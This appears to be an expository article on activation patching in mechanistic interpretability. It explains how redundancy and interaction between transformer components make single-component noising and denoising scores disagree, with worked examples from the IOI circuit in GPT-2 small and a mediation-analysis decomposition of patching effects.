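# Redundancy and interaction effects in activation patching experiments

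## Patching experiments and the assumption that effects add up

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the activation of one part (the numbers that part computes) with the activation it had on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Causal tracing and interchange intervention are other names for it, or for close variants.

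Most studies patch one part at a time and score each part by the effect of changing it while everything else stays as it was. These scores may not predict what happens when several parts change at once, because parts can substitute for each other, depend on each other, or feed into the same nonlinear function. Parts interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. Redundancy, where either of two parts is enough on its own, is one form of interaction.

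### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as this embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Layers never overwrite the stream, but a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

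Each layer holds two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between token positions. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and copies a weighted mix of what it reads there (the value vectors) into the current position. To say that a head "attends to" a token means only that the token gets a large weight. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and passes the stream through a bank of nonlinear units, the neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x_i for the stream that enters layer i, h_ij for the heads of that layer and m_i for its MLP, the update is

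x_(i+1) = x_i + Σ_j h_ij(x_i) + m_i( x_i + Σ_j h_ij(x_i) )

After the last layer, a step called layer norm rescales the stream, and a matrix turns it into logits, one score for each possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it.

Here, a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can patch or ablate on its own, whether an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activation that a separate method has extracted).

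The formula shows why additivity is a natural guess and why it can fail. Elhage and colleagues call the heads of one layer independent and additive, since each could run alone and the stream adds up their outputs. But m_i takes that sum as its input, and the next layer's heads read a stream that already contains this layer's output. The attention weights, the neurons and layer norm are all nonlinear, so contributions that add up in the stream need not add up in the model's output.

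### A patching experiment, step by step

A standard example pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use it to describe three runs of the model, repeated across components:

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the clean one, and save the activations of all components of interest.
2. Run it on the second prompt, the corrupted one, and record the output.
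3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes.
4. Compare the outputs of the second and third runs, then move to the next component.

If patching clean activations into a corrupted run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching in this direction is called denoising, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat denoising as a test of which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of which are necessary for it, and they warn that the two are not symmetric.

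The prompts are deliberately similar. Both are in English, have the same grammar, and call for a place name, so components that handle these shared features do much the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes little. A patching score therefore always depends on how the two chosen prompts differ.

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to an average over some reference set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda find mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Later components may also rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of reference set affects what the experiment tests.

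The usual output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Paris minus Rome. Zhang and Nanda rescale it by subtracting the corrupted run's value and dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because it is mostly linear in the residual stream, so what each component adds to the stream also adds to the logit difference, apart from the effect of layer norm. Probability doesn't add up this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

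### Coalitions and the value function

Talking about several components at once calls for some notation, and the standard choice comes from cooperative game theory. Let N be the set of components under study. A coalition S is the subset of N that the experimenter leaves intact in a run while ablating or patching the rest of N. The value function v(S) is the chosen output measure for that run. The two single-component scores are then

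noising score of A = v(N) − v(N without A)

denoising score of A = v(A alone) − v(none)

Researchers measure v directly when the set is small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value inputs of one attention head as three players. It uses clean activations for the players in the coalition and corrupted ones for the others, which takes 2³ = 8 runs per head. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) evaluates all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads. The full set of 144 heads in the language model GPT-2 small would have about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions.

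The word "intact" means different things in ablation and denoising. When an experimenter ablates some components and lets the others run, an intact component recomputes its activation from inputs that may include the output of damaged components upstream. In denoising, the experimenter pastes in the component's clean activation, which already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring one late component can therefore restore the whole behaviour even though the early components it depends on are still corrupted. The two procedures define different value functions, so a value of v(S) means little unless one knows how the experimenter set both the absent components and the present ones.

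The pairwise interaction of components A and B, with all other components held fixed, is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

Regrouped, this is what A contributes when B is present minus what A contributes when B is absent. Zero means that B makes no difference to A's contribution. The three simplest cases, scaled so that v(neither) = 0 and v(both) = 1, look like this:

| Case | v(neither) | v(first only) | v(second only) | v(both) | Interaction | Drop when one goes | Drop when both go |
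|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates synergy. Here, both terms describe the effects of interventions, whereas information theory uses them for statistical relations between variables.

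Interactions can also involve more than two components. Suppose a behaviour needs three components, so v is 1 only when all three are intact. Then v is 0 with any one or two of them intact, and every pairwise interaction is 0 when the third is absent. The whole effect is a higher-order interaction, the part of a joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for.

The sign of an interaction depends on whether a paper measures the effect of having components present or of removing them. The formula above measures the effect of having them present, and a positive value means synergy. Aghilar and colleagues use a loss, which falls as performance rises, but they arrange the four terms so that positive still means synergy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) starts from the full model and measures how much further the output drops when two components are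 removed together than the two single drops would predict. This flips the sign for pairs, as the last two columns of the table show. In the AND case, each single removal lowers the output by 1, so the single drops sum to 2, but the joint drop is only 1. The pair therefore looks sub-additive (−1) although the components cooperate. In the OR case, the single drops sum to 0 and the joint drop is 1, so the redundant pair looks super-additive (+1). Switching conventions doesn't change the sign of three-component interactions, but it flips the sign of four-component ones. Signs below follow the first convention, based on present components, unless noted.

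### From single scores to sets

If every interaction were zero, v(S) would equal v(none) plus a fixed number for each component in S. A component's noising and denoising scores would both equal that number, the effect of patching any group would be the sum of its members' scores, and the best set of k components would be the k with the highest scores. Studying 144 heads would take 144 patched runs and one baseline.

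Much of the work on circuits proceeds roughly as if effects add up. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task, and according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for discovering circuits build on activation patching. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes circuit discovery as a two-stage pipeline that scores each element and then selects a subset by score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from the output, patching connections one by one and pruning any whose effect falls below a threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the same individual effects instead of running each patch.

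Selecting components by their individual scores can miss the best set. In a made-up example, component A adds 0.4 to the output whatever else is present, while B and C add nothing alone and 1 together. Denoising scores rank A first and tie B and C at zero, so any pair taken from the top of the ranking contains A and has value 0.4. The best pair is B and C. Because that pair excludes A, no single ranking can give both the best single component and the best pair, however accurate its scores. (Noising scores identify the best pair here but can mislead when B and C are interchangeable.) *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) partly addresses this problem by training its scores on large sets of components patched together, so effects that appear only jointly can influence the scores. It still takes the first k entries of one ranking as its circuit of size k.

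Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the drop from patching a set of components. It equals the sum of the drops from patching each component alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components, where interactions are defined by removing components. For the table's AND row, the formula gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, and for the OR row, 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. A set of ten components has 1,013 interaction terms, and the scores from patching single components include none of them.

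Drawing on long practice with the technique, Heimersheim and Nanda hold that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space", and the structure of the residual stream gives some reason to expect this. But their claim is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and they list exceptions: components whose output depends on the current logit difference, and backup heads that compensate when another head fails. Researchers have tried to determine how often these exceptions matter, but mostly on one task.

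### The indirect object identification task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary, the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In this example, the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

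Wang and colleagues ablated activations by replacing them with averages over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the averages contain no information about repetition. Zhang and Nanda instead corrupt a sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The corrupted sentence still contains a repeated name, so a component that only registers that some name has occurred twice would behave the same in both runs, and patching would not reveal it.

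Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. They label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Other papers write this as L9H6.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
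| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the previous token heads' record to give the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final word, pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
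| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; as a group, take over when the name movers are out of action |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject. It is unclear why a model would have negative name movers, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as backup name movers because their effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers had been knocked out, but only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

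With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. In the notation above, this is v(S) for the coalition of the circuit's 26 heads. The MLP layers stayed intact throughout, so the circuit describes only the attention heads. An early hint of non-additivity came from the MLPs, because knocking out any single MLP after the first layer left performance good, but knocking out all of them after the first layer destroyed it.

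Some of the heads are natural candidates for the two patterns in the two-component table. The S-inhibition heads can only pass on a signal that the duplicate token and induction heads have produced, so these heads form an AND-like chain. The name movers and their backups look like an OR, since ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call IOI the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components. But IOI is one narrow sentence type, studied in one small, old model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's known redundancy comes partly from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

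## Why redundant and jointly required components escape single-component patching

Patching one component at a time, in one direction, uses only three of the four values in the two-component table. Noising leaves out v(neither), and denoising leaves out v(both). In the AND case, both noising scores are 1, but both denoising scores are 0 because restoring only one component has no effect. In the OR case, the noising scores are 0 and the denoising scores are 1. The additive pair scores 0.5 in both directions.

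Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C. Noising one component at a time identifies both A and B if C needs both inputs, but neither if either input is enough. Denoising does the reverse. One of their examples is an AND circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone doesn't help while the other word is still wrong.

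### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to whole circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They work with edges, which are connections from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver). Patching an edge changes the receiver's input from that sender and leaves the sender's other connections unchanged. A gate is a receiver B together with a group of senders.

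A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour while everything outside it is corrupted. To test whether a circuit is complete, Chen and colleagues remove it from the model and measure how much the behaviour degrades.

| Gate | Value of B | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers | Minimal faithful circuit keeps | Minimal complete circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 if all senders are intact, otherwise 0 | all edges | one edge or none | all edges | one edge |
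| OR | 1 if any sender is intact, otherwise 0 | one edge or none | all edges | one edge | all edges |
| ADDER | sum of the intact senders' contributions | all edges | all edges | all edges | all edges |

The last two columns differ because an OR gate needs only one working input, while an AND gate needs all of them. Even a perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard backups.

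Chen and colleagues built all three gates in a toy one-layer transformer whose two heads feed their summed output x into a single function. For AND and OR, each head outputs 1. The function max(0, x − 1) gives 1 if both heads are intact and 0 otherwise, which is an AND. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) gives 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 otherwise, which is an OR. The heads are identical in both cases, but one head alone falls short of a threshold in the AND and already reaches a ceiling in the OR.

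The search method determines how much of an OR gate a noising search recovers. ACDC, a greedy search, deletes the first OR edge it tests because the second is enough to preserve the output. It then keeps the second because the first is gone, so the search order determines which edge remains. EdgePruning trains an on-off weight (a mask) for every edge, rewarding faithfulness and penalising size, so it also keeps one OR edge, and which one depends on the initial weights. EAP, a linear estimate based on gradients, scores each edge with all the others in place. Neither OR edge matters while the other is present, so EAP drops both.

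Chen and colleagues rate greedy search and learned masks as faithful but incomplete under noising, and complete but unfaithful under denoising. They rate linear estimation as neither faithful nor complete in either direction, because it misses every OR gate under noising and every AND gate under denoising.

They also claim that any circuit decomposes into these three gates, which is too strong for single receivers. Suppose B needs any two of three senders. Noising one sender leaves two, which is enough, and denoising one alone is not enough. All six scores are 0, so noising and denoising both miss all three senders.

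### Separating the gates in GPT-2 small

The recovery rules can be used to label edges. Chen and colleagues run the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND, those that appear only in the denoising circuit count as OR, and those that appear in both count as ADDER.

The labels are wrong if the noising and denoising searches differ in granularity. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will contain weaker ADDER edges that the smaller circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues measured this problem on the IOI task by fixing the noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Their misalignment scores compare the effect of removing one edge into a receiver with the effect of removing two, which should be about the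 same for a true AND gate. The AND labels were least reliable when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and the OR labels when it was much larger, so Chen and colleagues chose circuits of equal size.

Two circuits of the same size always produce as many AND labels as OR labels, whatever the network contains, because each consists of the shared edges plus a remainder that is labeled AND in one circuit and OR in the other. The ratings above also imply that greedy search and learned masks mislabel some edges as ADDER, because they keep one edge of a gate that they otherwise miss, and that edge then appears in both circuits.

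To check the labels, Chen and colleagues randomly removed one or two edges of the same gate, 30 times per receiver, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing a second edge added little to the shift for AND gates but a lot for ADDER gates. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak confirmation, since an edge gets the OR label largely because removing it alone has little effect.

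They then compared ordinary noising circuits with circuits from a combined search that uses both directions. The tasks were IOI, completing a date range such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

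The combined circuits were also more reproducible. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per setting from different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. This is how many more disagreements the noising circuits had on IOI:

| Search method | 100 edges | 1,000 edges | 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| EdgePruning | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

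The ordering is consistent with this account because EAP drops both OR edges, so it makes no arbitrary choice between them. For EdgePruning, the excess is 8 to 10% of the circuit at all three sizes. An experimenter who runs such a search once and interprets every surviving edge is partly interpreting the effects of the random seed.

With ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. Because the combined circuits hardly improved on the noising circuits, Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

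The most suggestive result is that AND gates in the IOI circuits from ACDC mostly join heads with different roles, while OR gates almost always join heads with the same role. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head (AND), while several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head (OR). These roles come from the earlier circuit analysis by Wang and colleagues and were not used in the labelling, so the match is some evidence that the labels capture real structure.

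### Whether real components behave like gates

The best-known redundant components only approximate Boolean gates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as lossy OR gates. If a head normally adds X to a logit, its backup adds less than X when the head is ablated, and they cite a figure of about 0.7X. Suppose the backup adds nothing while the main head works. With X scaled to 1, the pairwise interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7, instead of the −1 of an exact OR gate. Ablating the main head alone still lowers the logit by 0.3, so whether a search keeps that head depends on the threshold the experimenter sets.

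Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds, which suggests that much of the circuit is closer to additive than to Boolean. The kind of gate that two components appear to form can also depend on the prompts. If both feed a smooth S-shaped function, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top, they may look like an AND on prompts where they are weakly active and like an OR on prompts where they are strongly active.

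*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B into Boolean clauses and counts the clauses on which two tasks conflict. This approach is appealing because it can show that an edge used by both tasks need not be a point of conflict if one task has an alternative through an OR gate. But a Boolean clause can't distinguish a full substitute from an alternative that restores only 70% of an effect.

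### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these failures to the counterfactual theory of causation behind patching. Under this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. The theory works poorly for effects with more than one sufficient cause.

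Overdetermination occurs when several causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect, like two simultaneous fatal shots. In Mueller's neural network example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that the third neuron's activation is 0.02 with neither input, 0.98 with one and almost 1.00 with both. Ablating either input alone lowers the activation by about 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by about 0.98.

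In preemption, one sufficient cause operates and prevents another from operating. In the standard example, two people throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock shatters it before the second, which would also have shattered it, can hit it. Backup heads follow this pattern. Mueller says that ablation finds the primary component but misses the backup until the primary is disabled, whereas *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) holds that changing either cause alone doesn't change the outcome. Which description fits a network depends on how fully the backup compensates. If it compensates fully, ablating one component at a time misses both the primary and the backup.

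Denoising can also miss a preempted backup, although under the gate account it should recover every member of an OR group. The backup is idle in the clean run because the primary is working, so patching its clean activation into a corrupted run restores nothing. Mueller suggests injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, which would help here. One can also ablate the components already found and look for new ones that begin to matter. With overdetermination, there is no already-found component to start from, and Mueller thinks that some search over sets of components may be necessary.

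Besides missing backups, single-component patching can rank them above the primary components. For GPT-2 small on IOI, *Slaying the Hydra* reports a noising score of 0.14 for the primary name movers and 0.74 for their backups. The ranking reverses, to 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups, when the score is averaged over runs that also hold some downstream components at their clean values, which stops those components from compensating for the patch.

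It is less clear how common plain overdetermination is. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But he argues that the problem remains even when effects are graded, because researchers apply a threshold to decide which components to include. A component whose effect is small only because another compensates for it is still left out.

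### Non-transitivity

Patching can also miss a component that has no substitute, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who survives by ducking a rolling boulder. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it.

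A small network can have the same structure. Let neuron A raise neurons B and D by equal amounts, and let the output be B − D. Patching B alone changes the output, and patching A changes B, but patching A does not change the output because its effects through B and D cancel. If A can set B to any value B can take, and every path from A to the output runs through B, then the output must depend on A whenever it depends on B. Mueller considers these conditions unlikely to hold for single neurons or heads, which have many other inputs and many paths around them. The whole residual vector at the end of a layer could be such a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

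Mueller's case study concerns a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for "next item in a sequence" with no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output measure. He found features for specific numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that. The original search missed these features because they had too little net effect on the final output. It isn't clear whether their effects cancelled or were merely small.

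Scoring every component by its effect on its neighbours would recover such chains, but it would also make the graphs much larger. Mueller's search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the prompts more than they reflect counting.

### Components that suffice under patching but are dispensable under ablation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch shows only a sufficient way to change a behaviour. Researchers often present such a patch as proof that they have found *the* mechanism, but other components might work equally well, and the model might not need the patched ones. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network.

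The network has n carriers, components that each write a fixed direction into the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient αᵢ(x) that depends on the input x. A linear readout s(x) adds up their contributions, with weight βᵢ for carrier i, and the sign of s(x) is the decision. Take a donor input x_A with a positive readout and a receiver input x_B with a negative one. Then

patching carrier i changes s(x_B) by βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B))

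ablating carrier i changes s(x_B) by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B)

The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much its level differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its level at the receiver. Neither effect limits the size of the other. Khemais's example sets every βᵢ to 1, every αᵢ(x_A) to 1, every αᵢ(x_B) to −0.5, and s(x_B) to −1. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5 to the readout, which raises it to +0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, which leaves the readout at −0.5 and the decision unchanged. The construction works for any n ≥ 2.

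Khemais attributes the gap to redundancy. In the sense used here, the carriers are redundant with respect to the decision but not the readout s. When the output measure is the decision, patching one carrier is enough and patching more changes nothing, so the carriers form an OR group. When the measure is s, their effects are additive because s is a plain sum.

The theorem assumes that the carriers write additively in fixed directions, that deleting one leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, and that the readout is linear. The second assumption rules out backup behaviour, so the dissociation can occur without self-repair. This assumption fails in real transformers, where ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais tested 39 ablations on five small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task. The simplified model predicted the ablated network's answers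 less accurately when the measured interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

In another network trained on the same task, patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the top answer in 85% of validation pairs. After Khemais ablated that site by editing its weights, the network still answered 57% of the receiver-type inputs correctly. Patching and ablation give clearly different estimates of how much the site matters. But this was the only site in that network that sufficed under patching, so the experiment does not test the theorem's most striking case, in which several carriers each suffice and none is necessary.

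## The interaction term inside a patching score

The gap between a component's noising score and its denoising score measures interaction, and an experimenter who has both scores can compute it without further runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues build on this by treating patching as causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, the cause is smoking, the outcome is stroke, and the mediator is the widening of small veins. In a patching experiment, the cause is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the outcome is the output measure, and the mediator is the component.

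### Three effects from four runs

Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt, and M(a) for the activation of component M on the clean prompt. Y(a) is the output measure on the clean prompt. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output measure on the clean prompt after the experimenter has overwritten M with its corrupted activation. The four possible runs give three quantities:

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

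pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

mediated interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Noising estimates the NIE, and denoising estimates the PIE. In the sum of PIE and INT, the terms Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′) cancel, which leaves

NIE = PIE + INT

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any network. INT is the pairwise interaction I(A, B), where A is M and B is everything else that changes with the prompt. INT is therefore +1 if A and B form an AND, and −1 if they form an OR.

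The effect of switching the prompt while M keeps its corrupted activation is the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). The total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′), equals PIE + PDE + INT. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which INT is the whole effect. A drug activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. The activated proteins do nothing without the drug, so the PIE is zero, and the drug does nothing if the proteins stay inactive, so the PDE is zero too. The proteins' score would be the entire benefit under noising and zero under denoising.

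The names vary between fields and between papers. According to a footnote in *Slaying the Hydra*, denoising here measures what Pearl called the natural indirect effect in 2001. Noising measures what the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the total indirect effect. The study of smoking and stroke, by contrast, uses "natural indirect effect" for the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, which matches the usage here.

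VanderWeele also gives a four-way decomposition, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents it with the same formula for the mediated interaction. The four-way version splits the direct effect into two parts by comparing the runs with others in which the mediator is held at an arbitrary reference level. If that level is the corrupted activation, one part is zero and the decomposition reduces to the three-way version. An experimenter who chose zero as the reference level would generally get a fourth term.

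### The bypass around every component

In a transformer, no component can carry the whole effect of a change of prompt, because the residual stream always provides a path around it. For an attention head, this path consists of the stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP reads, which the model also adds to the MLP's output. The earlier stream therefore influences the output both through the component and around it. In the causal inference literature, such a variable is a "recanting witness", a known reason why an indirect effect may fail to isolate one path.

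Let h be the component's output and r the contribution of the bypass, with h′ and r′ for their values on the corrupted prompt. Later layers receive only the sum. If Ψ is the function that the rest of the network computes from this sum, the four runs are

Y(a) = Ψ(r + h)

Y(a′, M(a)) = Ψ(r′ + h)

Y(a, M(a′)) = Ψ(r + h′)

Y(a′) = Ψ(r′ + h′)

Noising changes h while the bypass is clean, and denoising changes h while the bypass is corrupted. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising score "pure" because denoising prevents the bypass from carrying the change of prompt. But this score depends on context as much as the noising score does, because it measures the component's effect while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. One could equally take the noising score as the baseline and treat the denoising score as that baseline plus an interaction.

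Components in later layers recompute in all four runs and belong to Ψ, not to the bypass. If a later head compensates for the loss of M, that compensation appears in INT only as a nonlinearity of Ψ.

### Interaction as curvature

The size of INT depends on how strongly Ψ curves. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the component and δ_B = r − r′ the change in the bypass. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Integrating the slope of Ψ along δ_M gives the effect of changing the component at a fixed bypass. INT is the difference between that effect with a clean bypass and with a corrupted one, so a second integration, along δ_B, expresses INT in terms of second derivatives. The derivation requires a smooth Ψ, and softmax attention, layer norm and the usual GELU neurons are all smooth.

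As a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(x) = x², with both corrupted values equal to 0 and both clean values equal to 1. The four runs give 4, 1, 1 and 0, so INT is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula also gives 2, because the second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere and both changes are 1.

The formula implies that |INT| is at most the norm of H̄ times the product of the lengths of the two changes. INT is therefore zero if either change is zero, or if Ψ is affine (a linear map plus a constant), because an affine map's second derivatives are zero. INT can also be zero when Ψ is curved, as long as the curvature does not couple the two directions of change. Nonlinearity inside M affects INT only through the size of δ_M.

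Similar prompts produce small changes in both the component and the bypass. If both changes halve, the PIE roughly halves, while INT falls to about a quarter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how INT depends on distance by gradually moving the activations of six IOI heads from their clean values towards their corrupted ones. INT changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, falling for name mover 9.9 and rising for S-inhibition head 8.6.

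### When noising and denoising agree

To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several small models by NIE and by PIE, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.989. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it substituted three unrelated names. For the greater-than task, in which the model completes a date range with a later year, it was 0.517.

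Most heads do nothing for any given task, as *Slaying the Hydra* notes, so these rank correlations partly reflect the order of scores that are all close to zero. A low value can therefore overstate the disagreement about the heads that matter. Still, agreement generally falls as the prompts move apart, as the curvature formula predicts. This pattern may also explain why Vig and colleagues found nearly additive effects in a 2020 study of gender bias, which they took as support for assuming no interaction. Their corruption changed only the profession in each prompt, so the clean and corrupted activations were close.

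Choosing closer prompts does not solve the problem. When the corruption only swaps the names, the two rankings agree partly because neither can reveal the heads that detect a repeated name.

Tracr translates short hand-written programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers a network whose mechanism they already know. The downstream map in these compiled models has little curvature, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that INT is very small in them. They describe such networks as piecewise affine, and a piecewise affine map can still produce interactions if the four runs fall on different pieces. For example, the function max(0, x − 1) makes an AND gate out of two heads. But the compiled models largely lack the interactions found in trained ones, so they don't test a localisation method on the main difficulty.

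### Which heads each ranking misses

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small shows how far apart the scores can be. Averaged over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, its scores are

PIE 2.575 + INT −2.281 = NIE 0.294

Restoring this one name mover in a corrupted run raises the logit difference more than restoring any other single head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only about a ninth as much, and eleven heads have higher noising scores. Name mover 9.6 is a more extreme case. It ranks second of 144 heads by PIE (1.085) but 142nd by NIE (−0.473), above only the two negative name movers. Its negative NIE means that corrupting it alone improves the model's performance.

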